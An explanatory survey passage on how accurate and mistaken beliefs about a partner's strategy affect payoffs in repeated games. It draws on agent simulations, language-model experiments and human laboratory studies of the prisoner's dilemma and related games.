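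A simple game shows how this can happen against a fictitious player. Both players get 4 if they both choose A and 3 if they both choose B. If they choose differently, the one who chose A gets 1 and the other gets 2. A fictitious player chooses A only if it has seen A more often than B. Suppose HBA's prior favours types that play B, so it opens with B. To move its opponent to A, it must now play A for two rounds while the opponent plays B. Compared with staying with B, this loses 2 in each of those rounds and gains 1 in each later round, so HBA comes out ahead only over at least seven rounds. An agent that plans only five rounds ahead will stay with B for all 10,000 rounds, even if it knows exactly how its opponent works. Each further round of B also adds one to the number of rounds of A needed to move the opponent.

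### Why looking further ahead can enlarge or shrink the effect

Albrecht and colleagues found that a longer planning horizon sometimes made the prior matter less and sometimes more. Both effects appear in the earlier example, where the partner is either grim trigger or an unconditional defector. Suppose an HBA agent adds up its payoffs over the next $n$ rounds. If $n$ is 1, it defects regardless of its beliefs. For larger $n$, opening with cooperation gains $2n-2$ against grim trigger and loses 1 against a defector, so the agent cooperates if it gives grim trigger a probability above $1/(2n-1)$.

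| Rounds considered | Probability needed | Agent with a prior of 10% | Agent with a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never cooperates | Defects | Defects |
| 2 | 33% | Defects | Cooperates |
| 5 | 11% | Defects | Cooperates |
| 6 | 9% | Cooperates | Cooperates |

With a horizon of one round, the two priors lead to the same move. With a horizon of two to five rounds, they lead to different moves. If the partner is grim trigger, the difference is permanent, and over 100 rounds the optimist earns 300 and the pessimist 104. With a horizon of six, the difference disappears again. Albrecht and colleagues give the same reason for the larger effects they saw, which is that a short-sighted agent may not notice differences between types that appear only later in the game.

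A long horizon can also shrink the effect by letting an agent repair a bad start. *E-HBA* (Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy, 2015) describes a prisoner's dilemma partner that cooperates only if the agent has cooperated in each of the last four rounds. An agent that looks three moves ahead will prefer to defect. With the usual payoffs, winning this partner over earns 5 in five rounds, the same as defecting throughout, but over six rounds it earns 8, compared with 6 from defecting. An agent that knows its partner's type from the start can therefore still lose most of the gains from cooperation because it doesn't look far enough ahead.

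### The most accurate prior may not be the most profitable

Relative to the uniform prior, the utility prior tended to raise HBA's own payoff, and the Stackelberg prior tended to raise the opponent's payoff, the sum of the two payoffs and their product. The loss-minimising versions gave similar results. The random prior didn't differ consistently from the uniform one on any measure, so concentrating probability on fewer types doesn't by itself explain the gains.

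Albrecht and colleagues compare this to the machine learning principle of optimism under uncertainty. An agent with the utility prior opens as if it had met a profitable partner. If it hasn't, it soon learns the true type and adjusts. The uniform and random priors spread their weight over types that have nothing in common, so the agent's opening moves aren't directed towards any particular goal.

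This result is surprising because the uniform prior seems to have been the accurate one in the 100-round games. If the same method generated all ten types, each was equally likely to be the true one. An agent that holds the correct prior and plans through to the end of the game can't do better on average by adopting a false one. The utility prior's advantage in these games therefore probably came from HBA's limited horizon.

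In the grim trigger example, optimism can make up for short-sightedness. Suppose 20 percent of partners play grim trigger, the rest always defect, and the continuation probability is 0.9. Cooperating conditionally earns 13.2 on average and defecting earns 10.8. An agent that looks only two rounds ahead cooperates only if it believes that more than 33 percent of its partners play grim trigger. With the correct belief of 20 percent, it defects and earns 2.4 less than it would by cooperating. If it wrongly believes that half of its partners play grim trigger, it cooperates and earns the full 13.2 on average.

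Concluding that agents should generally start out optimistic would be risky. The utility prior accounts for how much the agent can gain from each type, but not for how much it loses if it is wrong. This omission matters less in these games, where every payoff lies between 1 and 4. In the earlier example where an exploited agent loses 20, the same prior would lead the agent to make the mistake with the largest loss. The loss-minimising priors do account for such losses, but they assume a simplified agent that only approximates HBA, so Albrecht and colleagues warn that the resulting bound on the loss may be wrong.

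The study also provides little direct evidence about the prisoner's dilemma. For the 10,000-round games, Albrecht and colleagues removed every game in which the opponent had an action that was best whatever HBA did, since a fictitious player would choose it every time. This excluded the prisoner's dilemma, so the study covers it only in the 100-round games, where it is one of 78. Albrecht and colleagues defend using small games on the grounds that they could test every game of this kind and trace why each result occurred. They expect the main findings to hold in more complex settings, but these experiments don't test that.

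### When the true type is missing

In the study of priors, HBA's list always included the true type. Albrecht and colleagues removed this advantage in *E-HBA*, which uses the same 78 games. They gave HBA five types and ran every experiment twice, once with the true type on the list and once without it. Each game lasted 5,000 rounds. For comparison, they tested several *expert algorithms*, which choose among a few ready-made strategies according to how much each has earned so far, without modeling the opponent.

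HBA earned more than every expert algorithm when the true type was on its list. When the true type was missing, the opponent's moves often ruled out every listed type, so HBA ended up playing at random and did substantially worse than the expert algorithms. It still made useful predictions in some games where the list included a type similar to the true one, particularly when the players had no conflict of interest.

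Albrecht and colleagues also tested a combination of the two approaches, which gives the types' forecasts more weight the better they have fitted the opponent's past moves. When the true type was on the list, this raised one expert algorithm's payoffs by up to 15 percent. When it was missing, the combination generally did about as well as the expert algorithm alone. However, the measure of fit is flawed because a type that gives two possible moves equal probability always gets full confidence, as neither move counts against it.

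A missing type did less harm in an earlier test by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy. They used *level-based foraging*, a game in which players with different skill levels collect food on a grid and sometimes have to join forces to load it. HBA had two teammates. The types on its list were four simple behaviours, such as going to the nearest food, designed for players who could see the whole grid. In fact, the teammates could see only part of it, and some were learning algorithms that weren't on the list. HBA still earned more than twice as much payoff per unit of time as three alternative algorithms. It often mistook the learners for one of the simple types, but this did little damage because the learners had come to behave much like those types.

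Albrecht and Ramamoorthy also had 186 visitors to a science exhibition play a 20-round prisoner's dilemma, with the payoffs used here, against either HBA or another learning algorithm. The designers gave HBA a short list of simple behaviours they thought people might use. HBA earned about as much as the other algorithm, but the two players' combined payoff was significantly higher with HBA, so the visitors seem to have received most of the benefit.

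### Agents that look for partners like themselves

HBA values only its own payoff. In *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025) built the Bayesian Reciprocator, an agent that also values its partner's payoff, weighted by the probability it assigns to the partner being a Bayesian Reciprocator too. If it can give up 1 so that its partner gains 3, it does so when that probability is above one third.

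The agent starts with a 50 percent probability that its partner is a reciprocator and divides the rest among the other types. In the basic version, these are selfish players, which care only about themselves, and altruists, which value everyone's payoff equally. The agent also tracks what its partner has reason to believe about it. A partner that refuses to help after the agent has refused may be a reciprocator responding in kind, while one that helps anyway is probably an altruist.

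The simulations include errors, in which a player takes a random action instead of the one it intended. Errors do more damage early on. Suppose 5 percent of actions go wrong, and a reciprocator accidentally refuses to help in the first round. The agent's probability that it has met a reciprocator falls from 50 to 9 percent, below the one third it needs in order to help. If the partner has already helped three times, the same accident leaves the probability almost unchanged, at about 67 percent. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compare the effect of early errors to the importance of first impressions among people.

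*Intention Inference Under Execution Noise* (2026) derives a general condition for this kind of forgiveness. If a share $\varepsilon$ of moves are the opposite of what the player intended, an observed defection is more likely to be an accident than a choice only if the agent had expected its partner to choose cooperation with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$. Rarer errors require more prior trust. With errors in 5 percent of moves, the agent must have been more than 95 percent sure that its partner would choose to cooperate. Noise also makes that trust harder to acquire, because a partner that always intends to cooperate will appear to do so in only 95 percent of rounds. An agent that takes moves at face value will therefore end up right at the threshold.

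Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested how their agent, a reciprocator, spreads through a population in which players tend to copy those with higher payoffs. Selfish players won when each pair played only one or two games together. From three games on, reciprocators became the most common type. With nine games per pair, they outcompeted selfish players as long as errors affected fewer than 30 percent of actions. At higher error rates, they needed longer relationships to succeed, because players took longer to identify one another. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, cooperation among simple strategies such as tit for tat broke down at error rates above 10 percent, while the reciprocator remained the most successful at two to three times that rate.

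The agent was much more sensitive to errors in what players saw than to errors in their actions. In one version of the simulation, players met only once but could watch each other's games. Cooperation survived when more than 20 percent of actions went wrong, but selfish players took over once players misperceived 7.5 percent of what they watched. Beliefs stay aligned when an action goes wrong because everyone sees the same thing, whereas a player who misperceives an action wrongly assumes that the others saw it the same way. In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, private misperceptions similarly turn a single mistake into a lasting conflict.

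Some misidentifications were more harmful than others. The agent usually recognised a selfish player after a few games, which protected it from exploitation. It took longer to tell an altruist from another reciprocator, because both start by cooperating. In the meantime the pair kept cooperating, so the agent missed only the chance to exploit the altruist.

Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues set the starting belief at 50 percent to encourage cooperation at the beginning, and found that the results didn't depend on the exact value. The figure isn't an estimate of how common reciprocators are, since their share changes as the population evolves. The exact value may not have mattered because helping took little from a player compared with what it gave the other. In a typical game, a player could give up 1 to give another 6, so any belief above one sixth was enough to start cooperating. As in the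 study of priors, the agent's list included every type it could meet, so these results show how well it copes with noise, but not with types missing from its list.

### The cost of misjudging a teammate

Researchers in *ad hoc teamwork* study how an agent works with unfamiliar partners without prior coordination. Their usual assumptions limit how well this work applies to cooperation between self-interested agents. *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2025) lists collaborative behaviour by the teammates as one of the key assumptions, and *Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of existing work gives all teammates the same reward. In such studies, an agent may misjudge its partner's abilities or way of communicating, but not its willingness to cooperate.

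Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, measured how accurate beliefs about teammates must be before acting on them is better than ignoring them. In their simplest model, acting on a correct belief gains 1 and acting on a wrong one loses $c$, so the break-even accuracy is $c/(1+c)$, the same formula as the cooperation threshold in the earlier examples. In one simulation, a coordinator assigns tasks to twelve workers whose preferences it has to infer. The required accuracy rose from 66 to 78 percent as the penalty for a bad assignment increased. In level-based foraging, it rose from 32 to 64 percent.

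The direction of the error also mattered. In level-based foraging, a coordinator that underestimates its teammates sends too many of them to each item of food. This wastes effort, but the team never fails to load the food, so the required accuracy for this kind of error was about 70 percent whatever the penalty for failure. Overestimating teammates leads to failed attempts, which did less harm than the wasted effort when the penalty was low and more harm only when it was high. The same reversal occurs in the supergame, where trusting too much does less harm than trusting too little until the loss from being exploited is large enough.

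Accuracy was a poor guide to payoff. Beaumaster and Schrater trained several programs to infer the workers' preferences, and these were right only 42 to 53 percent of the time, which is below the break-even standard. Acting on their beliefs was still better than doing nothing in 33 of 35 tests, because fewer than 0.4 percent of their errors were of the damaging kind.

In other cases, accuracy understated the risk of mistaken beliefs because several agents made the same mistake. Suppose two agents each misjudge a teammate 20 percent of the time, and the team suffers only if both are wrong. If their errors are independent, this happens 4 percent of the time. If they always make the same errors, it happens 20 percent of the time, even though each agent is just as accurate. Beaumaster and Schrater found this effect in Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give each other hints. They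 gave each player one of two hidden conventions for interpreting hints, which the others had to infer. When all observers shared the same wrong beliefs, the team lost between 17 and 35 percent of the benefit that correct beliefs could have provided, except in the version where a single mistake could end the game.

Missing types remain a problem. *ReCollab* (2025), for example, still draws each teammate from a finite set of types. Its agent identifies the most likely type and plays the best reply to it, which can be a mistake even when the probabilities are right. In the first section's example, the agent did better by giving its partner another chance, even though the partner was probably an unconditional defector.

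*Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues, 2026) shows how a list of partner types can be incomplete even if it covers everything partners are able to do. The agent in the study infers a partner's abilities by simulating how partners with different abilities would carry out a task and comparing the results with what the partner actually did. The first version assumed that each type of partner would follow one optimal plan. In 225 recorded games, the 15 human players often followed other plans, and the agent could mistake a player's choice for an inability. Its estimates improved substantially when it considered several plausible plans for each set of abilities.

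The loss itself can also be hard to measure, because researchers need to know how much the best possible reply to a partner would have earned. In small matrix games, a program can calculate this. In larger games, researchers usually have to estimate it by training a new agent with that partner alone. *JaxAHT* (2026) reports that agents trained with many different partners sometimes earned more than this estimated maximum. No reply can earn more than the best one, so the estimates must have been too low, and losses calculated from them would be too small.

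## Experiments with language models

The agents in the simulations had an explicit list of types and updated the probability of each by Bayes' rule. A language model playing a repeated game has no such list. It reads the rules and the past moves, writes out some reasoning and names an action. To find out what type it assigns to its partner, researchers have to question it or examine its internal state.

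*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) did both with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a mid-sized model (14 billion parameters) that reasons at length before it answers. The model played 250 games of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used here, 50 against each of five fixed opponents: an unconditional cooperator, an unconditional defector, tit for tat, grim trigger, and a player that cooperates at random half the time. Each game lasted 30 rounds, but the model wasn't told this. Its prompt gave a 70 percent chance of another round each time, showed the moves from at most the last ten rounds, and didn't name the game or the opponent's strategy.

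After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Tirapongprasert and colleagues cut the text off and asked it, in multiple-choice form, which of the five opponents it was facing and whether it would cooperate or defect. They treated the probabilities it gave to the answers as its belief and its intended action at that point. The table compares these probabilities before the reasoning started and after it ended.

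| Opponent | Correct type, before | Correct type, after | Probability of best move, before | Probability of best move, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional cooperator | 2% | 88% | 27% | 83% |
| Unconditional defector | 91% | 96% | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 0% | 26% | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 10% | 21% | 41% | 88% |
| Tit for tat | 49% | 51% | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning improved the model's choices against every opponent except tit for tat. Against tit for tat, where the best move is always to cooperate, reasoning halved the probability that the model cooperated.

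### Belief tends to move before action

The model's belief about its opponent usually settled before its choice of action. The belief reached its final value at a median of 29 percent of the way through the reasoning against an unconditional defector, 40 percent against an unconditional cooperator and 88 percent against tit for tat. The action settled at about 98 percent. Against every opponent, changes in belief predicted later changes in action better than changes in action predicted later changes in belief. In one round against an unconditional cooperator, the model started leaning towards defection about five sentences after it became sure of its opponent's type.

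This order of events suggests that the belief guides the action, but it isn't proof. Tirapongprasert and colleagues deleted single sentences and found that some deletions changed what followed. They did not test whether giving the model a different belief changed its action.

In the table, against the four opponents other than grim trigger, the model gave cooperation a probability of 66 to 73 percent before reasoning and defection a probability of 65 to 94 percent after reasoning. Some of the defection against tit for tat may therefore come from a general drift towards defecting as the model reasons, rather than from a mistaken belief about the partner.

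### Wrong beliefs with and without a loss

The model identified the random opponent only 26 percent of the time, yet it gave the best move, defection, a probability of 87 percent. A random opponent's moves don't depend on the model's, so defecting earns 3 per round on average and cooperating earns 1.5. A model that mistakes this opponent for an unconditional defector predicts a payoff of 1 per round but earns 3 on average. The mistake doesn't reduce its payoff, because defection is the best reply to both types.

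The model lost many points against grim trigger, although its results look equally good, with 21 percent correct identification and 88 percent on the best move. Its probability of defecting averaged 63 percent in the first ten rounds and 93 percent in the last ten. A model that defects so often can score 88 percent only if defection counts as the best move once the punishment has started. The score is calculated separately for each round, so it leaves out the points lost by triggering the punishment. Over 30 rounds against grim trigger, defecting throughout earns 34 points, while cooperating throughout earns 90.

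### How tit for tat comes to look like a defector

Against tit for tat, the model named the wrong opponent at the end of nearly half of the rounds, and its identification got worse as the games went on. The average probability it gave to tit for tat fell from 56 percent in the first ten rounds to 43 percent in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55 to 73 percent. Each time the model defected, tit for tat defected in the next round. As mutual defections filled the visible history, the model increasingly mistook its opponent for an unconditional defector and kept defecting.

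In 94.6 percent of the rounds that ended with the wrong opponent, the model had held the right answer at some earlier point in its reasoning. In one game, by round 10, it was almost certain of tit for tat for about 17 sentences. Its text then returned to a defection of its own in round 3, and within eight sentences the probability of tit for tat had dropped to nearly zero. In round 17 of another game, the model considered reciprocity early on, then turned to the idea that its partner was punishing or exploiting it. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also used a method that translates a model's internal activity into the words it is disposed to produce. Words about exploitation appeared there 605 tokens before the model wrote any. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

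The 94.6 percent figure probably overstates how often the model discarded knowledge it had. A reading that switches between five options over a long text is likely to be right at some point, and the model already picked tit for tat in half of these rounds before it began reasoning. The round 10 case is better evidence because the model held the right belief firmly and for some time. Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt became rarer in later rounds whether or not the belief was correct.

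Once both players are defecting, the model can win tit for tat back by cooperating. With a continuation probability of 0.7, going on defecting is worth 3.3 and restoring cooperation is worth 7. But if the partner is an unconditional defector, the two-round test described earlier costs 1.7 on average. The test is therefore worthwhile only if the model gives tit for tat a probability above

$$\frac{1.7}{1.7 + 3.67} \approx 32\%,$$

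compared with about 10 percent when the continuation probability is 0.9. A model that gives tit for tat less than that is right, by its own beliefs, to keep defecting. The stated chance of continuing also understated how long the games would last. With 20 rounds left, defecting to the end earns 20 and restoring cooperation earns 57.

### What ten rounds can show

Some of the model's errors were unavoidable. If the visible history is ten rounds of mutual defection, the other player could be an unconditional defector, tit for tat, or a grim trigger that has started punishing. If the three are equally likely initially, even a perfect reasoner identifies the right one only a third of the time. Mutual cooperation is ambiguous in the same way, because an unconditional cooperator, tit for tat and grim trigger all cooperate with a cooperator.

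The evidence that separates tit for tat from an unconditional defector may be a single cooperative move in round 1, which drops out of view in round 12. An agent that updated its belief every round and carried it forward would still benefit from that move after forgetting it. This model had to infer its opponent's type again each round from the moves still shown. Tirapongprasert and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, a low probability for the true type is not always an inference error.

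The window can't explain every error, because in the round 10 case the model could still see the whole game when it dropped the right answer. To separate forgetting from faulty updating, researchers could compare the model's beliefs with those of a Bayesian program given the same ten rounds. They could also rerun the games with the full history visible. Until then, the drift towards the unconditional defector is a finding about one mid-sized model with a short memory, playing opponents that never adapt.

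### A proof that reasoning agents converge

*Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) reaches a more optimistic result by extending the theorem of Kalai and Lehrer to agents that don't reliably choose the best action. Language models produce their answers by random sampling, so Kang considers an agent that draws one type at random from its posterior and plays the best reply to that type. With payoffs scaled from 0 to 1, this lowers the agent's expected payoff by at most the probability that two independent draws would disagree. That limit is 0.5 if the agent is split evenly between two types and about 0.02 if it is 99 percent sure of one. As the posterior concentrates on the truth, the loss disappears, and play comes to resemble an approximate Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain more than a little by changing strategy.

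The proof needs several assumptions:

- The partner's true strategy is on the agent's finite list and has a positive prior.
- Every listed strategy gives every action at least some small probability in every situation.
- Each wrong strategy on the list keeps making measurably different predictions from the true one as the game actually unfolds.
- The game isn't one like rock-paper-scissors, where players have no stable pair of fixed actions.

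The theorem is consistent with the experiment with tit for tat, because permanent mutual defection also counts as an equilibrium here. The experiment also violates one of the theorem's assumptions, since tit for tat and unconditional defection predict the same moves during mutual defection. The two papers disagree more fundamentally about whether language models update their beliefs roughly as Bayes' rule requires. Kang relies on earlier research to argue that they do, but Tirapongprasert and colleagues watched a model abandon a correct and confident belief in the middle of a round without receiving new evidence.

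Kang also ran tests in which Qwen 3.5-27B, a fairly small model, played 200 rounds against a copy of itself. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player got 0 for mutual defection and −5 for cooperating with a defector. One version of the agent chose its action directly, another predicted the other player's next move before choosing, and a third, the planner, followed the procedure in the theorem. The table gives the share of rounds 161 to 180 in which both players did what counted as success in the test.

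| Test | Direct choice | Predict, then choose | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium outcome | 60% | 100% | 88% |
| Mutual cooperation, with a prompt to expect grim trigger | 0% | 100% | 98% |
| The same, with payoffs learned from noisy results | 0% | 0% | 71% |

The results for "any equilibrium outcome" don't measure cooperation, because mutual defection counted as success. In the test of cooperation, the prompt told each player to strongly expect the other to play grim trigger. The planner's 98 percent therefore shows how much a prior can affect the outcome, not that the model discovered a cooperative partner by itself. Within the planner, the language model only picked a label for the opponent from a list of eight strategies. Ordinary code then simulated the possible replies and chose the best one.

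The hint about grim trigger probably mattered because, while both players cooperate, five of the eight listed strategies fit the history perfectly, including the unconditional cooperator. If the model picks that label, the code will recommend defecting. The theorem also doesn't cover these tests, because six of the eight strategies never make a random move, and because the partner is itself a planner that can switch between strategies, so its full strategy isn't on the list. It is mildly encouraging that the planner did well anyway.

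The success of "predict, then choose" is harder to explain. An agent that predicts cooperation and picks the best reply for a single round should defect, since that earns 5 instead of 3. The model must have been doing something else, perhaps following the hint about grim trigger. When it had to learn the payoffs, its cooperation fell to zero.

### Using a belief is easier than forming one

Kang's planner leaves the inference to the model and the calculation to code. A test of a stronger model, GPT-5.4, suggests that inference is the harder part for language models. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) had models play repeated hide-and-seek, a game in which each player chooses one of two actions. The seeker wins if the choices match, and the hider wins if they differ. The opponents were programs with known rules for updating their beliefs about the player, so the researchers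 could compare a model's reports with the truth.

GPT-5.4 chose the best action in 66.7 percent of 54 decisions when it had to work from the history, and in 96.3 percent when the researchers gave it the opponent's actual beliefs. Asking it to write down what the opponent believed did not reliably improve its forecasts. In a separate set of 24 matches, its reports of the opponent's beliefs had more than twice the squared error of a constant guess of 50 percent.

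Smaller models showed a similar gap. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to forecast an opponent's moves and gave it the opponent's type and settings. It forecast well with that information, but its error more than quadrupled without it. Omitting the information half the time during training recovered part of the loss. Size by itself didn't help. As a seeker against one of the more sophisticated opponents, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 lost about 5 points per match and the 72-billion version lost 13.

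Better play didn't require better beliefs. After training on good actions, Qwen2.5-7B went from losing 13.5 points per match as a seeker to winning 2.3, but in related tests, its reports of the opponent's beliefs were still worse than a constant guess. A researcher who looks only at payoffs could therefore mistake a useful habit the model has learned for an understanding of its partner.

Hide-and-seek is a game of pure conflict, so these results concern inference, not willingness to cooperate. The test of supplied beliefs covered only six matches, but the results suggest that a model as strong as GPT-5.4 can fail to work out who the other player is, even if it can choose well once it knows.

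Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, found a related weakness in six older models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The models played rock-paper-scissors against two simple bots. One bot repeated its move after a win and, after a loss, switched to the move that beats its last one. The models finished 14.6 points ahead of it on average, compared with 6.3 for people. The other bot repeated its move after a loss and, after a win, switched to the move that its last one beats. People finished 24.7 points ahead of this bot on average, but the models finished 15.6 behind, and DeepSeek-R1 finished 52.7 behind. Both bots are predictable, so a player that learned its opponent's rule would beat either. The models' results fit better with fixed habits, which would work well only against the bot they happened to suit.

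### When partners change

An agent's beliefs should also depend on whether it will meet the same partner again. In a human experiment by Montero-Porras and colleagues, people cooperated in 56.1 percent of rounds when they kept one partner and in 28.5 percent when partners were shuffled. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, Gao and Raffo (2026) gave five small open models a similar task, with a payoff of 4 instead of 5 for defecting on a cooperator. Most did not react as people did. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round of both versions. When partners were shuffled, Gemma 7B's cooperation fell only from 93 to 88 percent, and Phi Mini's rose from 28 to 50 percent.

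By the definition used here, excessive cooperation lost Qwen 100 points, even though it earned 300 with shuffled partners and people averaged 157. Qwen's partner cooperated every time and had no memory with which to punish a defection, so constant defection would have earned 400. Qwen did better than people because its partner was more cooperative.

These results are weak evidence about language models in general. Gao and Raffo ran one game of 100 rounds for each model and condition and report no statistical tests. The models are small and from earlier generations. The prompt also described each model as a human decision-maker with limited ability to compute optimal strategies. Gao and Raffo did not measure what the models believed, so the models may have cooperated because they expected every partner to reciprocate, or simply out of habit.

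Newer and larger models respond strongly to the structure of the game. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash alongside the older GPT-4o and the smaller Qwen3-30B in four social dilemmas. It scaled payoffs so that 0 meant everyone defected and 1 meant everyone cooperated. In single-round games, the average payoff was 0.07, and every model except GPT-4o almost always defected. The average rose to 0.59 when players kept the same partner across rounds. When partners changed every round but each player could see its partner's record, the average was 0.32. It was 0.23 when the record also showed whom the partner had played and how those players had behaved.

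Changing partners shouldn't have made cooperation impossible, because Tewolde and colleagues prove that the fullest records can support it as well as a lasting partner can. Doubts about the partner seem to have played a part. When partners changed, a language model classified 58 percent of the models' explanations as mentioning uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies. Models also cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record yet. This may be because partners without a record appear at the start of a game and the models became less cooperative over time.

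Over-cooperation therefore seems specific to certain small or older models. Newer models more often err towards distrust, at least with unfamiliar partners. None of these studies tests the strongest models of late 2026, and GPT-5.4 is the only newer model whose beliefs about an opponent have been compared directly with the truth.

### Recognising a language model's strategy

An agent that meets a language model needs a prior about how such partners behave. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tried to supply one in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*. They trained a small neural network on simulated play to recognise four strategies: unconditional cooperation, unconditional defection, tit for tat, and *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move if the other player cooperated and changes it otherwise. The network identified the strategy correctly about 94 percent of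 the time when 5 percent of moves were random errors. Huynh and colleagues then used it to label ten-round games between language models.

No model's play fitted a single type. GPT-4o's play matched win-stay, lose-shift in 34 percent of cases, unconditional cooperation in 26 percent and unconditional defection in 10 percent. Llama 3.1 405B's matched win-stay, lose-shift in 47 percent. Mistral Large's play was spread fairly evenly over all four strategies. Under the same rules, unconditional defection was more common when the prompt was in Arabic or Vietnamese. A prior learned from a model's play in one language may therefore be wrong for the same model in another.

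These models are all from 2024, and the shares are uncertain. Ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit three of the four strategies equally well, so Huynh and colleagues gave such games several labels. They also excluded every game that the network classified with 90 percent confidence or less. Those games may contain strategies missing from the list, such as grim trigger. The 94 percent accuracy applies only to simulated players that followed one of the four strategies.

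An agent that confuses win-stay, lose-shift with tit for tat can lose a little or a lot, depending on which strategy its partner uses. With the payoffs from the earlier sections and a continuation probability of 0.9, constant defection earns 31.1 against win-stay, lose-shift, because that partner returns to cooperation after every mutual defection. Steady cooperation earns 30, so an agent that mistakes this partner for tit for tat and cooperates loses only 1.1. An agent that makes the opposite mistake and defects throughout against tit for tat earns 14 instead of 30.

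## Laboratory games and surveys with people

People who lose points in a repeated game may have misjudged their partner, judged the partner correctly but chosen badly, or cared about more than points. Experimenters can't tell which from the moves alone, so they ask players what they expect their partner to do and pay them more for accurate answers.

The payment has to make honesty the best policy. In a common scheme, a player reports a probability $r$ that the partner will cooperate. The player then wins a fixed prize with probability $1-(1-r)^2$ if the partner cooperates and $1-r^2$ if the partner defects. For a player whose real belief is $p$, the chance of winning is

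$$p\,[1-(1-r)^2] + (1-p)(1-r^2),$$

which is highest when $r = p$. A player who believes 70 percent wins 79 percent of the time by saying so, 75 percent by saying 50 and 70 percent by saying 100. Because the prize is fixed, a cautious player has no reason to shade the answer.

### What players expect in each round

Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel (2024), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games: An Experiment*, used a payment rule of this kind with 302 people. Some played a finite game of exactly eight rounds. The others played an indefinite game that continued after each round with probability 7/8, so it also lasted eight rounds on average. Mutual cooperation earned each player 51 and mutual defection 39. If only one player defected, the defector earned 63 and the cooperator 22. Players met a new partner in each supergame. They played four supergames before hearing anything about beliefs, so that the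 questions wouldn't shape their approach to the game. After that, in each round, they chose their own move and then stated the chance that their partner would cooperate, before seeing the partner's move.

Average beliefs were close to the truth. Across all rounds of the last few supergames, they differed from the actual cooperation rate by less than one percentage point in the finite game and by about two in the indefinite game. Errors were larger in some individual rounds. In the indefinite game, players underestimated cooperation by 11 points in round 1 and about 6 in round 2, and were roughly right after that. In the finite game, they overestimated it by 9.5 points in round 7 and 3 in round 8. These figures come from Aoyagi and colleagues' 2022 working paper; the published article also describes beliefs as generally accurate with some systematic deviations.

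Players took into account whether the game was about to end when predicting their partner's next move, rather than simply expecting a repeat of the last one. After seven rounds of mutual cooperation, players of the indefinite game put the chance that their partner would cooperate in round 8 above 95 percent. Players of the finite game, who knew that round 8 was the last, put it below 60 percent after the same history.

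The early pessimism in the indefinite game probably did most players no harm. By the formula given earlier, players in this game earn more on average by cooperating if the chance of meeting a reciprocator is above 19 percent. Slightly more than 80 percent of players cooperated in round 1, so the average belief, though 11 points too low, was still near 70 percent, far above the threshold. Pessimism mattered for the minority with much lower expectations. Of the players who put the chance of cooperation in round 1 below 50 percent, only 39 percent cooperated, compared with 94 percent of those who put it above 50.

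Players' forecasts were least accurate after an early betrayal. Aoyagi and colleagues checked whether each forecast fell in the same third of the scale (low, middle or high) as the actual cooperation rate. In round 2 of the indefinite game, 80 percent of forecasts did, but only 29 percent did among players who had cooperated in round 1 and whose partner had defected. As in the first section's example, the partner might be an unconditional defector or might be playing suspicious tit for tat.

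### Which types people believe in

A series of forecasts can reveal what type a player thinks the partner is, which a forecast for one round can't. Aoyagi and colleagues illustrate this with a player who considers three types: an unconditional defector, an unconditional cooperator and grim trigger. The player puts the chance that the partner will cooperate in round 1 at 60 percent, so the unconditional defector must have a probability of 40 percent. The player then defects while the partner cooperates, and puts the chance that the partner will cooperate in round 2 at 10 percent. Only the unconditional cooperator would cooperate again after that, so its prior probability was a tenth of the remaining 60 percent, or 6 percent, and grim trigger's was 54 percent.

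No single player passes through enough different histories for this to work with a realistic list of types. Aoyagi and colleagues therefore sorted players by the strategy that best fitted their moves and estimated one set of beliefs for each group. The table shows the results for five groups in the indefinite game. Lenient grim trigger punishes forever once two consecutive rounds have included a defection. The last two columns compare the payoff of each group's strategy with that of the best strategy, on a scale where mutual defection is worth 0 and mutual cooperation 1.

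| Strategy played | Share of players | Main belief about others | Payoff by own beliefs, as share of best | Payoff against actual play, as share of best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 36% | 28% grim trigger, 25% tit for tat | 99% | 94% |
| Grim trigger | 18% | 80% grim trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Lenient grim trigger | 11% | 31% lenient grim trigger | 100% | 100% |
| Unconditional cooperation | 11% | 80% unconditional cooperation | 61% | 74% |
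| Unconditional defection | 9% | 100% unconditional defection | 100% | 77% |

In the last row, a false belief lowered earnings. The defectors thought everyone else always defected, and if that had been true, no strategy would have earned more than theirs. Fewer than a tenth of the others always defected, and the defectors earned 23 percent less than they could have.

The unconditional cooperators lost about as much, but for a different reason. They thought most others would cooperate whatever happened, and against such partners they would have earned the most by defecting throughout. Since they cooperated anyway, a more accurate belief might not have changed their strategy. They may have cared about their partner's payoff as well as their own.

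Some losses occur even when people know their partner's strategy, so mistaken beliefs about the partner can't explain them. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, people played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against robots that they knew would follow grim trigger. Some still made strategic errors, such as cooperating after they had already defected, even though grim trigger never cooperates again after a defection.

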